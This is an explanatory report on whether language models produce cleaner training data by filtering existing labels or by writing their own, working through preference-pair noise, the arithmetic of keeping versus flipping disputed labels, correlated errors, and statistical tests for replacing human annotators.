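# Language models as selectors and as annotators: when filtering data is more reliable than labelling it

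## What it means for a model to select data or to annotate it

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then learns from smaller datasets that developers assemble for specific purposes. The examples in these smaller datasets usually have labels, which may record that an answer is correct, that a web page is relevant to a search, or that one reply is better than another. For a long time people wrote nearly all of these labels, but language models now do much of this work. A model acts as a selector when it only accepts or rejects existing examples and labels, and as an annotator when it produces the labels itself.

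Data that a model selects are often cleaner than data it annotates, even though both roles rely on the same fallible judgment. Following one example through the possible arrangements shows fairly clearly where the difference arises.

### One pair, three pipelines

Much of the data that shapes a model's behaviour comes in preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Response A gives Canberra in a single line, and response B gives Sydney, with a pleasant paragraph about the harbour. A hurried worker likes the paragraph and wrongly marks B as chosen. That mark is the original label.

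In the first pipeline, a model checks the worker's label and can only keep the pair or drop it. If the worker chose B but the model ranks A higher, the model drops the pair. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system of this kind for customer support, in which a model filters existing annotations but does not produce the labels that require knowledge of the operation. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples. Compared with training on the unfiltered batch, training on the filtered one raised the share of relevant documents retrieved in the top 75 by 3.8 percentage points and citation quality by 1.9, while three other measures did not change significantly.

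In the second pipeline, the model can overwrite the label, which is called relabelling, or flipping when there are only two options. The Canberra pair now stays in the dataset with A marked as chosen, so a correct example replaces a wrong one. But on some other pair the worker will have been right and the model wrong, and the same rule then introduces an error. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) tests a version of this on tutoring transcripts, where a checking model returns "retain" or "revise" for each label and its decision is final. The first label there also comes from a language model, sometimes the same one that checks it.

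In the third pipeline no worker appears. The model reads the prompt and both responses, picks A, and that choice is the label.

When the worker and the model agree, all three pipelines yield the same label. When they disagree, the second and third pipelines usually still match, because a two-way choice leaves only one alternative to the disputed label. Those two differ if the model overwrites labels only when its confidence is high, or if seeing the existing label sways it. The main choice is therefore whether to drop a disputed pair or trust the model on it. All three pipelines can use the same judgment from the model, but they do different things with it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) represents any judge, human or machine, as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns 1, −1 or, for indifference, 0.

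### How the pairs train a model, and what a wrong one does

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways, which Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, sets side by side. The older way first trains a reward model, which assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y given a prompt x. The usual training loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

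Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It trains the language model π on the pairs directly, with a frozen copy π₀ as the point of reference:

−log σ( β log[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)] ).

Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model.

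In both formulas, a wrong label swaps "chosen" and "rejected". Mislabelling the Canberra pair therefore trains the model towards Sydney, which is worse than dropping the pair, which would favour neither answer.

Such errors are common. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the noisy share of the preference pairs in use at 20 to 40%, and report similar rates for crowd workers (19–37% on one benchmark), reward models and prompted language models. To test the effect of noise, they treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted the labels at set rates, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on them for summarisation and dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response outscored that of the model before training. Below a noise rate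 of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels are random. Stronger regularisation did not generally protect against noise, but dropping low-confidence pairs helped against some kinds.

These are small models by present standards, and "noise" there means disagreement with another model. But the direction of the effect is fairly clear. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), preference accuracy (how often the trained model scores the preferred response higher on test pairs) fell from 63.63% to 55.23% as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. The accuracy of a DPO variant designed to tolerate noise fell by almost the same amount. The original dataset also contained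 errors before any labels were flipped.

### Retention, accuracy and agreement

The retention rate is the share of examples that a selector keeps. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question–answer pairs about two books on a scale of 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. It kept 313 of 425 pairs for one book (74%) and 1,554 of 2,269 for the other (68%), and it removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. Retained accuracy, the share of kept labels that are correct by a trusted standard, also depends on how many pairs were bad to begin with, so it can't be calculated from these rates alone.

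The trusted standard is usually human judgment, so a third measure, human agreement, tends to serve as a proxy for accuracy. It is how often a model's judgment matches that of either single annotators or their consensus, and the two rates can differ considerably. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer response A. A model that picks A agrees with the consensus, but with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On that pair, 70% is the highest agreement with single annotators that a model can achieve, even though it looks mediocre alone.

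Reported agreement figures also need interpretation. On 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that models agreed with people around 80% of the time, and 90.33% at best, while models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. The models may be more consistent judges, or they may share tendencies. In tasks where people also disagree, a low score reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the ability of the model. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found only moderate agreement between models and people in marking up passages of text, but the strongest models matched the average agreement among crowd workers. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) likewise reports at best moderate agreement for both people and models in labelling evaluative language.

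Raw agreement also includes agreement that would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for. Kappa subtracts the rate of agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label, from the observed rate, then divides the difference by its largest possible value. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. Two judges who each call 90% of items good would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they do agree on 82%, their kappa is 0.

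### The claim

Given a set of labelled examples, a model can act as a selector, which keeps some of the existing labels, or as an annotator, which labels every example itself. The selector's accuracy is the share of kept labels that are correct, and the annotator's accuracy is the share of its own labels that are correct. This report examines the claim that the same model, on the same examples, is more accurate as a selector.

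A model judges preference pairs no more accurately as a selector than as an annotator. The selector keeps only the pairs where the model's label matches the original one, so the model would give those pairs the same labels as an annotator. The two roles differ only on the disputed pairs, which the annotator must label and the selector leaves out. Each kept label has two judgments behind it, and if the two go wrong on different examples, they will agree on a wrong answer less often than either one gives a wrong answer. Selection therefore has this advantage only if the original labels carry some information of their own, and the advantage shrinks when errors are correlated, meaning that the model and the original labels are wrong on the same examples more often than chance would produce.

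The selector's dataset is also smaller, and probably easier. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) offers limited evidence of this for grammar corrections. Three votes by language models decided each label, and the filter kept only pairs with unanimous votes. When four people looked at 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs, they reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. Where they agreed, the models' label matched theirs in 77.4% of kept pairs and 57.9% of discarded pairs. This comparison of labels is weak because it rests on only 31 kept and 19 discarded pairs. But the difference in consensus suggests that this sort of filter removes many pairs on which people have no settled answer either, which is different from removing mistakes.

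The claim that filtering data can be more reliable than labelling it does not depend on the more familiar claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, though that may well be true of language models in many tasks. A model choosing between A and B does the same work whether its choice overrules a worker's label, confirms it or stands alone.

With more than two possible labels, the two claims begin to overlap. *SELF* (Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues, 2019), a method for training image classifiers on noisy labels, discards suspect labels instead of repairing them, on the grounds that spotting a wrong label can be easy while finding the right one among many classes is very hard. A classifier may be sure that a picture does not show a tiger but have little idea which of 99 other things it shows. This gap is absent in a preference pair, where rejecting one label means choosing the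 other, so any advantage of selection there has to come from the second judgment.

### Who drew the contrast

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the heading "LLM is not a long-context annotator but a good selector" in *What are the Essential Factors in Crafting Effective Long Context Multi-Hop Instruction Datasets?* They had models write questions that require facts from several places in long documents, then asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge the quality of the questions. On a sample that people had also judged, agreement between the models and people, measured by kappa, was low. But precision, the share of model-approved items that people also approved, was nearly perfect, at 96.43% for the better method.

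The evidence that models filter data more reliably than they label it is weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10 and set the cut-off at 8.5 because that value gave the highest precision on 200 labelled items, so the method favours precision by design. Precision also makes any filter look better when most items are good. Their alternative method, a plain yes or no, approved nearly every long item, so its precision is little more than the share of good items in the data. An appendix reports a kappa above 0.50 for the scoring method, which most people would call moderate agreement. Their ablation is better evidence for the selector, because human evaluators rated 94.8% of the finished data as high quality with the checking step and 78.3% without it.

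Chen and colleagues compared two measures of the same verdict. Their result shows that a model can be a useful filter even when its verdicts match people's poorly overall. However, their examples had no original human labels for the model to confirm, and they did not compare the filtered set with model-written labels, so the result does not show whether the labels a model keeps are better than those it would write. *Agent-in-the-Loop* makes nearly the same distinction, describing the model as "a validator rather than a generator", and it also does not test labels written by the model.

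### From noise filters to AI feedback

Models were used to select data long before they were used to annotate it. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, trace selection to Wilson, who in 1972 discarded training examples whose labels conflicted with those of their three nearest neighbours. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011, first published in 1999) turned the idea into a general procedure. It splits the data into parts, trains several classifiers on all parts but one, and uses them to predict the labels of the remaining part. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers predict a different label, and a consensus filter does so only if all of them do. On road images with about 23% of the labels corrupted, majority filtering raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 66.6% to 80.9%.

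Brodley and Friedl recognized most of the difficulties that still matter. Their analysis assumed that the classifiers err independently, and they worried that a filter discards rare but correct examples along with the mistakes. The consensus filter discards fewer correct examples, but they found that it kept at least half of the mislabelled ones at the highest noise level. They also found that keeping bad data hurt more than losing good data. They left relabelling for future work. By 2020, Bahri and colleagues had listed the options for a suspicious label as removing it, sending it to a person, or proposing a new one.

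These early filters learned from the data they were cleaning. A language model learns to judge from other data, which made it plausible to do without the original labels. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how, from 2022, Constitutional AI and related methods had models generate preference data from written principles, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Search engines also turned to model-generated labels. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and Craswell, 2023) reported relevance labels as accurate as those of human labellers, although simple paraphrases of the prompt changed the results unpredictably. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) finds both successes against crowd workers and warnings about this instability in the literature since then. It is hard to say how much selection the large developers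 do with models, because the documentation Chalkidis reviewed for six model families mostly leaves out how the companies filter their data.

Working systems now often mix the two roles. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes one in production for moderating short videos. If the model is highly confident, its label is kept, and the model acts as an annotator. Otherwise, a person also labels the video, and the label is kept if the two agree. If they disagree, a second person labels it and the majority decides. The designers considered using a second or third model at that point to save money, but decided against it because another model would often return the same label as the first.

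## The arithmetic of keeping, dropping and relabelling

Suppose that workers have labelled 1,000 preference pairs and got 750 right, and that a model judges the same pairs without seeing the labels and gets 700 right. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the model is right on 70% of pairs whether or not the worker was. The model then agrees with 525 of the 750 correct labels and disputes the other 225. It also disputes 175 of the 250 wrong labels and repeats the worker's mistake on the remaining 75.

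If the selector keeps only the labels the model agrees with, 600 remain and 525 of them are correct. That is an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 75% for the workers and 70% for the model's own labels.

Let h be the probability that the original label is right, and m the probability that the model is. The retention rate R and the retained accuracy A are

R = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

A = hm / R.

If neither the model nor the workers are always right, A is higher than m whenever h is above one half, and higher than h whenever m is above one half. So a model can be much less accurate than the workers and still improve their labels by filtering them. Likewise, workers who are right only 55% of the time would raise the accuracy of a 90% accurate model's labels to 91.7%, although the filter would discard 46% of the data.

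The same calculation is a standard result in learning from noisy labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) credits it to Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of random label errors in 1988. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier with a true error rate of e disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + e(1 − 2η). With η = 0.25 and e = 0.30, this gives 0.40, the share of pairs that the selector drops. The disagreement rate rises with e, so the candidate model that disagrees least with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. A developer can therefore rank selectors without clean labels, provided that the errors are independent.

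### Dropping a label and flipping it

Suppose the developer flips the 400 disputed labels instead of dropping them. This corrects 175 labels and spoils 225, which leaves 700 of the 1,000 labels correct. That equals the model's own accuracy, because flipping every disputed label gives the same dataset as having the model label every pair. Comparing removal with full relabelling therefore amounts to comparing the model as a selector with the model as an annotator.

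The annotator's 70% accuracy is an average over two groups of pairs. The model is right on 87.5% of the 600 pairs where it agrees with the worker, and on 43.75% of the 400 where it disagrees. The selector drops the second group. The average can be split this way even if the model's errors are not independent of the worker's. Selection therefore gives more accurate labels than annotation whenever the model is right more often when it agrees with the worker than when it disagrees.

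Whether removing or flipping the disputed labels improves on the original labels depends on w, the share of them that are wrong. Removal raises accuracy if w is higher than the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. Flipping raises accuracy only if w is above one half, since each flip corrects a wrong label or spoils a right one. In the example, w is 43.75% and 25% of all labels are wrong, so removal raises accuracy but flipping lowers it. If errors are independent, removal raises accuracy exactly when m is above one half. Flipping raises accuracy exactly when m is above h, whether or not errors are independent.

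The gap between the two conditions widens as the original labels improve. If 10% of the labels are wrong, removal helps when w is above 10%, but flipping still helps only when w is above 50%.

Real disputes often fall in this gap or close to its edge. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports a case in which a person and a language model each labelled 60 records with the permissions an AI agent should have. They disagreed on 20. A review attributed ten of these disagreements to the person's mistakes and eight to the model's, and judged two ambiguous, so flipping to the model's labels would have fixed only two more records than it spoiled. For a second label, the sensitivity of the data, the person was right in 17 of 24 disputes and the model in six, so flipping would have replaced 17 correct labels to fix six.

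Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, give figures for four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Several language models judged a sample from each dataset, and experts then settled every dispute between the models' combined verdict and the original label. Dividing the share of wrong labels by the share of disputed ones gives w:

| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels wrong | Disputed labels that are wrong (w) | Labels wrong if every disputed one were flipped |
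|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% | 13.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% | 9.4% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% | 22.5% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% | 16.3% |

Flipping every disputed label would have improved only one of the four datasets. Removing them would have improved all four, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts reviewed only the disputed labels. Every kept label therefore counts as correct, even where the models shared the original label's mistake. The comparison for flipping doesn't have this weakness, because shared mistakes stay in the data whether or not the disputed labels are flipped.

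A developer can also flip only the labels that the model disputes with high confidence. This raises w among the flipped labels, so flipping them may help even when flipping every disputed label does harm.

### When the errors coincide

Let c be the covariance between the two sets of errors, which is the probability that worker and model are both wrong minus the (1 − h)(1 − m) that independence would give. If h and m stay fixed, a positive c makes the two agree more often, and by the same amount on right answers as on wrong ones:

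A = (hm + c) / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − m) + 2c).

The extra pairs that enter the kept set are half right and half wrong, so they pull its accuracy towards 50%. In the example, at c = 0.05 the selector keeps 700 labels, of which 575 are correct, or about 82%. At c = 0.15 the accuracy is 75%, the same as before filtering. At the largest possible value, c = 0.175, the model repeats all the workers' mistakes and adds some of its own. The selector then keeps 950 labels, of which 700 are correct. The accuracy is about 74%, lower than before filtering, because the 50 labels it drops are all correct.

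Even there, the selector does better than the 70% accurate annotator. Correlation can make the filter useless when the model is less accurate than the original labels, but it can push retained accuracy below m only when the model is more accurate than they are. For example, with m = 0.90 and h = 0.75, retained accuracy starts at 96%, falls below the annotator's 90% once c passes 0.056, and reaches 88% when c is at its maximum of 0.075.

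None of this can be seen from the retention rate. A 70% accurate model with c = 0.05 keeps 70% of the labels at 82% accuracy. A 90% accurate model with independent errors also keeps 70%, but at 96% accuracy. Distinguishing the two requires a sample with trusted labels. Shared mistakes do turn up in such samples. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) cites a test in which two language models judged whether a replacement text kept the meaning of a quotation. The models agreed on 86 of 100 judgments, but both human experts chose a different label on six of those 86.

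Two judges' errors can coincide even if the judges share no training or habits, because some examples are harder than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 pairs are easy, with workers right on 95% and the model on 90%, and the other half are hard, with workers right on 55% and the model on 50%. The averages are still 75% and 70%, and the errors are independent within each half, but c is 0.04 over the whole set. The selector keeps 430 easy pairs, of which more than 99% have correct labels, and 250 hard ones, of which 55% do. The model is guessing on the hard half, so the filter discards half of those pairs without making the remaining labels any more accurate. Easy pairs make up 63% of the kept data, up from 50%.

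This is why the examples that survive a filter tend to be easy. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simple classifier trained on noisy labels, whose mistakes concentrate near the boundary between the classes. In the paper's illustration, retraining a classifier on its own predictions raised its accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the classes were far apart, but did not improve it when they were close together.

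Older filters had the same problem with correct but unusual examples. Brodley and Friedl used several different learning algorithms, hoping that at least one could learn the exception. Nguyen and colleagues start again from the full set of original labels in every round of training, so a hard example that the model rejects early can come back once the model has improved.

Whether the loss of hard examples matters depends partly on how good the labels are. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse a linear classifier trained on a fixed fraction of a very large dataset, chosen by a nearly perfect selector. They find that keeping the hardest examples is best when the original labels are also nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest is best when the labels are poor. A filter based on agreement favours easy examples in both cases, so by this theory its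 bias helps when the labels are poor and does some harm when they are good.

### The price in lost examples

With m = 0.90 and h = 0.75, a developer can have 700 labels that are about 96% accurate or 1,000 that are 90% accurate. To compare these, one needs a rate of exchange between accuracy and quantity. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* sets out the classic one, also from Angluin and Laird. To find a classifier with an error rate below ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

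n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers and η again the share of wrong labels. Random errors shrink the visible difference between a good classifier and a bad one by a factor of 1 − 2η, and it takes four times as much data to detect a difference half as large. Compared with perfect labels, an error rate of 10% therefore multiplies the data needed by about 1.6, and one of 25% multiplies it by four. Das and colleagues prove that in their own setting no method can avoid this dependence on the noise.

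As a rough rule, N labels with accuracy A are worth N(2A − 1)² perfect ones. The table applies this rule to original labels that are 75% accurate and assumes that all errors are independent. For filters that use three models, the table follows the approach of Brodley and Friedl, who calculated how often such a filter discards a correct label or keeps a wrong one.

| Labels used for training | Share kept | Correct among kept | Worth in perfect labels, per 100 originals |
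|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| Own labels of a 70% accurate model | 100% | 70% | 16 |
| Original labels that this model agrees with | 60% | 87.5% | 34 |
| Those that at least one of three such models agrees with | 89% | 81.6% | 36 |
| Those that at least two of the three agree with | 64% | 91.6% | 44 |
| Those that all three agree with | 26% | 97.4% | 24 |
| Own labels of a 90% accurate model | 100% | 90% | 64 |
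| Original labels that the 90% model agrees with | 70% | 96.4% | 60 |

Selection is clearly the better use of the 70% accurate model, while annotation is slightly better for the 90% accurate model, even though it produces less accurate labels than selection does. The two uses are equally good when the model is right about 88% of the time. The filter that requires all three models to agree produces the cleanest labels in the table but is slightly worse than using no filter. Removing examples raises label accuracy if the model is right more than half the time, but by this rule the gain outweighs the loss of data only if the model is right more than 62.5% of the time.

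These numbers are a guide at best. The rule assumes that the remaining errors fall at random, and the errors that survive a filter are the ones that two judges both found plausible. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much this matters. They trained a small classifier, which picks one of several named options for a message, on up to 2,818 examples written by a language model:

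| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All examples, labels left alone | 86.9% |
| Half of the examples, labels left alone | 84.8% |
| All examples, 20% of labels replaced at random | 83.5% |
| A fifth of the examples, labels left alone | 79.8% |
| All examples, 20% of labels replaced by the most easily confused option | 79.4% |

Random errors in a fifth of the labels did about as much harm as losing 60% of the data, close to the 64% expected from the rule for two-way labels. When the wrong label was always the most plausible one, the harm was closer to that of losing 80%. The two figures for replaced labels each come from a single training run, so a difference of about a point would mean little, but they differ by about four points.

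Their dataset also gives some evidence that errors surviving a filter are often confusions between similar options. An example stayed in only if a second, blind reading gave the intended answer, yet an independent model still disputed 3.5% of the labels in the test data. In 16 of the 33 disputes over questions with named options, the model chose the option that the researchers had identified as the most easily confused. A filtered dataset with 4% wrong labels is therefore probably somewhat worse than one with 4% random errors.

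*Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) compared spending a fixed budget on new examples with spending it on repeated labels for old ones, and found that repeated labels became more valuable as noise increased. Dropping a label may not require losing the whole example. The method in *Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2019) drops a disputed label but keeps the image as unlabelled training data, which worked significantly better than discarding both. An annotator has the advantage that it can label new examples, which have no original label for a selector to check.

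### More than two labels, and free text

With k > 2 possible labels, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the alternatives, the probability of agreeing on a wrong one falls from (1 − h)(1 − m) to (1 − h)(1 − m)/(k − 1). With ten labels and the same accuracies of 75% and 70%, the selector keeps 53% of the data, and 98.4% of what it keeps is correct. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of a correct label than in a two-way choice. This advantage shrinks if both judges tend to choose the same wrong label, and if they always do, the two-way formula applies again.

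Relabelling is riskier when there are more than two possible labels, because you can know that a label is wrong without knowing which one is right. Suppose that 60% of the disputed labels are wrong, and the model has the right answer for only half of those. Replacing all the disputed labels with the model's answers then corrects 30% of them and introduces errors in the 40% that were right. With only two possible labels, the replacement would correct all of the 60% that were wrong, which would be enough to justify it.

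In free text there may be no label to compare at all, and the selector simply accepts or rejects what someone has written. Two rates then describe it: φ, the share of correct answers that it keeps, and ψ, the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Retained accuracy is

A = hφ / (hφ + (1 − h)ψ),

and removal raises accuracy whenever φ is above ψ. In the two-way case φ equals m and ψ equals 1 − m, so a single number fixes both. For free text they can move separately, and a model's skill at writing answers determines neither.

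This notation comes from Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, a study of training on model-written data. They prove that in an idealised two-way problem with unlimited data, a classifier trained on the kept labels becomes perfect if the original error rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. At that limit, half of the kept labels are correct, so with enough data the filter only has to leave a majority of correct labels.

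Feng and colleagues also show that a model can often write a right answer without being able to select it. They trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, and its preferred answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of them. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close in only 19.2%. A good outside selector could therefore have collected about three times as many right answers as the model could give unaided. They argue that ranking answers is much simpler than writing them, which seems reasonable for eigenvalues, though the agreement formula does not depend on it.

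Rejection of free-text answers is also biased. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, found that language models used as judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. So φ depends on how conventional an answer is, and filtering removes a larger share of the unconventional valid answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does something like selection without a separate filter. A model attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts whose final answer matches the label. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a wrong label has no effect if the model never produces that answer, because every attempt then earns the same reward. The example is wasted, much as if it had been removed. A wrong label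 does active harm only if the model sometimes makes the same mistake, which is another form of the correlated error in the two-way case.

With 800 training problems, this waste alone cut average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 44.5% to 36.1% when the share of such unreachable labels rose from 10% to 50%. Yang and colleagues raised accuracy at 50% noise to 44.9% by relabelling cautiously. They replaced a label with the model's most common answer only if that answer had stayed the same over time and was becoming more frequent.

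### The formula against measured labels

The experiments of Das and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the arithmetic. They deliberately corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, using a method that protects the privacy of labels. They trained a classifier on the corrupted labels and had it label the same images again. Then they trained it once more, either on all of its own labels (the annotator) or only on those that matched the given ones (the selector). The predictions in brackets come from the ten-label formula with independent errors:

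| Given labels correct | Model's labels correct | Share kept (predicted) | Kept labels correct (predicted) | Test accuracy, all model labels | Test accuracy, kept labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.6% | 59.3% | 31% (22%) | 76.2% (86%) | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| 57.1% | 81.6% | 55% (47%) | 92.7% (98%) | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 76.7% | 89.3% | 76% (69%) | 95.9% (99.6%) | 86.7% | 87.7% |

In every row the kept labels are more accurate than both the given labels and the model's own. Full relabelling also improved the data, because the model was more accurate than the given labels in every row, but training on only the kept labels gave a better classifier, even when they covered less than a third of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the given labels in the least noisy setting were 68.1% correct and the model's were 66.5% correct. The 56% of labels on which the two agreed were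 94.8% correct. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) finds an effect in the same direction in a simulated two-class problem with flipped labels, where discarding the examples that a first classifier gets wrong improves a second one.

The independence formula is too optimistic in all three rows of the table, though. The selector kept more labels than predicted, and more of them were wrong, as happens when c is positive. This is probably because the classifier had learned from the same labels it was checking and had memorised some of their errors. A language model that has never seen a dataset's labels avoids this source of correlation, but hard examples and tempting wrong answers can still mislead it in the same way as the people who wrote the labels.

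## Models tested as replacements for human annotators

Whether a model is more useful as a selector or an annotator depends on how accurate its labels would be. For many tasks nobody can measure this directly, because human judgment defines the right answer and people disagree. Researchers have instead compared models with people by asking whether the labels would get worse if a model replaced one annotator.

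### Leaving one person out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each example, compute the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as the left-out person.
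2. Count how often the model scores at least as high as the left-out person, and how often the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check that the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of model labels.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

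Suppose the model and one of the people do equally well on 70 of 100 examples, while the model does better on 16 and the person on 14. The model then does at least as well as the person on 86% of examples, and the person does at least as well as the model on 84%. That difference is far too small to show that the model is better, but with ε at 0.1, the test only has to rule out that the model is worse by ten points or more, and it does (p is about 0.016 before the correction). Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

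For tasks with fixed categories, an annotator that always gives the majority label provably gets a perfect score on the test. The test therefore measures closeness to the consensus, and it doesn't penalize a model for mistakes that most annotators also make.

The test covered ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on SummEval, where people rate summaries, when given plain instructions, but two did when the prompt included four labelled examples. Even a good model is unlikely to pass if the remaining annotators are inconsistent, because the comparison becomes too noisy.

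### When different people label each example

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every example. Preference data rarely meet this requirement, since they often come from a large pool of people who each judge a few pairs. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon and Reichart, published a version without this requirement, *ALTRA-TEST*, which compares whole panels instead of individuals. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for any number of annotators.

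The AltRA-Test draws a random sample of examples, with replacement, and three human labels for each. It computes alpha for these labels, replaces one label per example with the model's, and computes alpha again. The experiments repeated this 300 times. A model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha with the model's labels is no more than a set margin below alpha with only human labels. The margin is 0.1 × (1 − R), where R is human agreement, so disagreement may grow by at most a tenth.

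Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). In 49 of those 71, the mixed panel agreed more than the human one. With the best of up to five prompts for each model, passes rose to 95 (47%), but that figure is slightly inflated because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass.

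Neither figure is a good measure of how the best models perform, because 11 of the 18 models were small open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The three Gemini models and two GPT-5.6 models together passed in 61 of 94 pairs.

One dataset, of CIFAR-10 images, had known answers that the test could be checked against. A typical person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people agree strongly, as they do on these images.

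### What a pass means when people agree little

The margin grows as human agreement, R, falls. If one of three labels comes from a model guessing at random, two of the three pairs compared include that label, so the panel's agreement drops to about a third of R. This loss of 2R/3 is smaller than the margin when R is below about 0.13, so a random guesser would pass given enough examples. In simulations with limited samples, Omar and colleagues found that a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below it.

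They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and it is lenient even then. By the same calculation, if people agree with one another at 0.2, a model that agrees with them at only 0.08 could pass, given enough data. If people agree at 0.6, the model needs about 0.54 to pass.

This matters particularly for preference data. In most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2, and for synthetic speech it was 0.01. If a model passes on such data, replacing a human annotator with it would change little because the annotators barely agree with each other, but passing doesn't show that the model's labels or the annotators' are good enough to train on.

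Both tests also compare the model with one typical person. If the original labels are the consensus of several people, a model can pass and still be less accurate than those labels. Flipping the labels that differ from the model's would then make the dataset less accurate.

### Agreement with single votes

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for one, each comparison usually has a single vote. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with these votes on about 62% of 10,000 comparisons. They mainly wanted to estimate such rates using fewer human votes. By choosing which comparisons to check, they narrowed the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide with about 870 votes, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing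 method.

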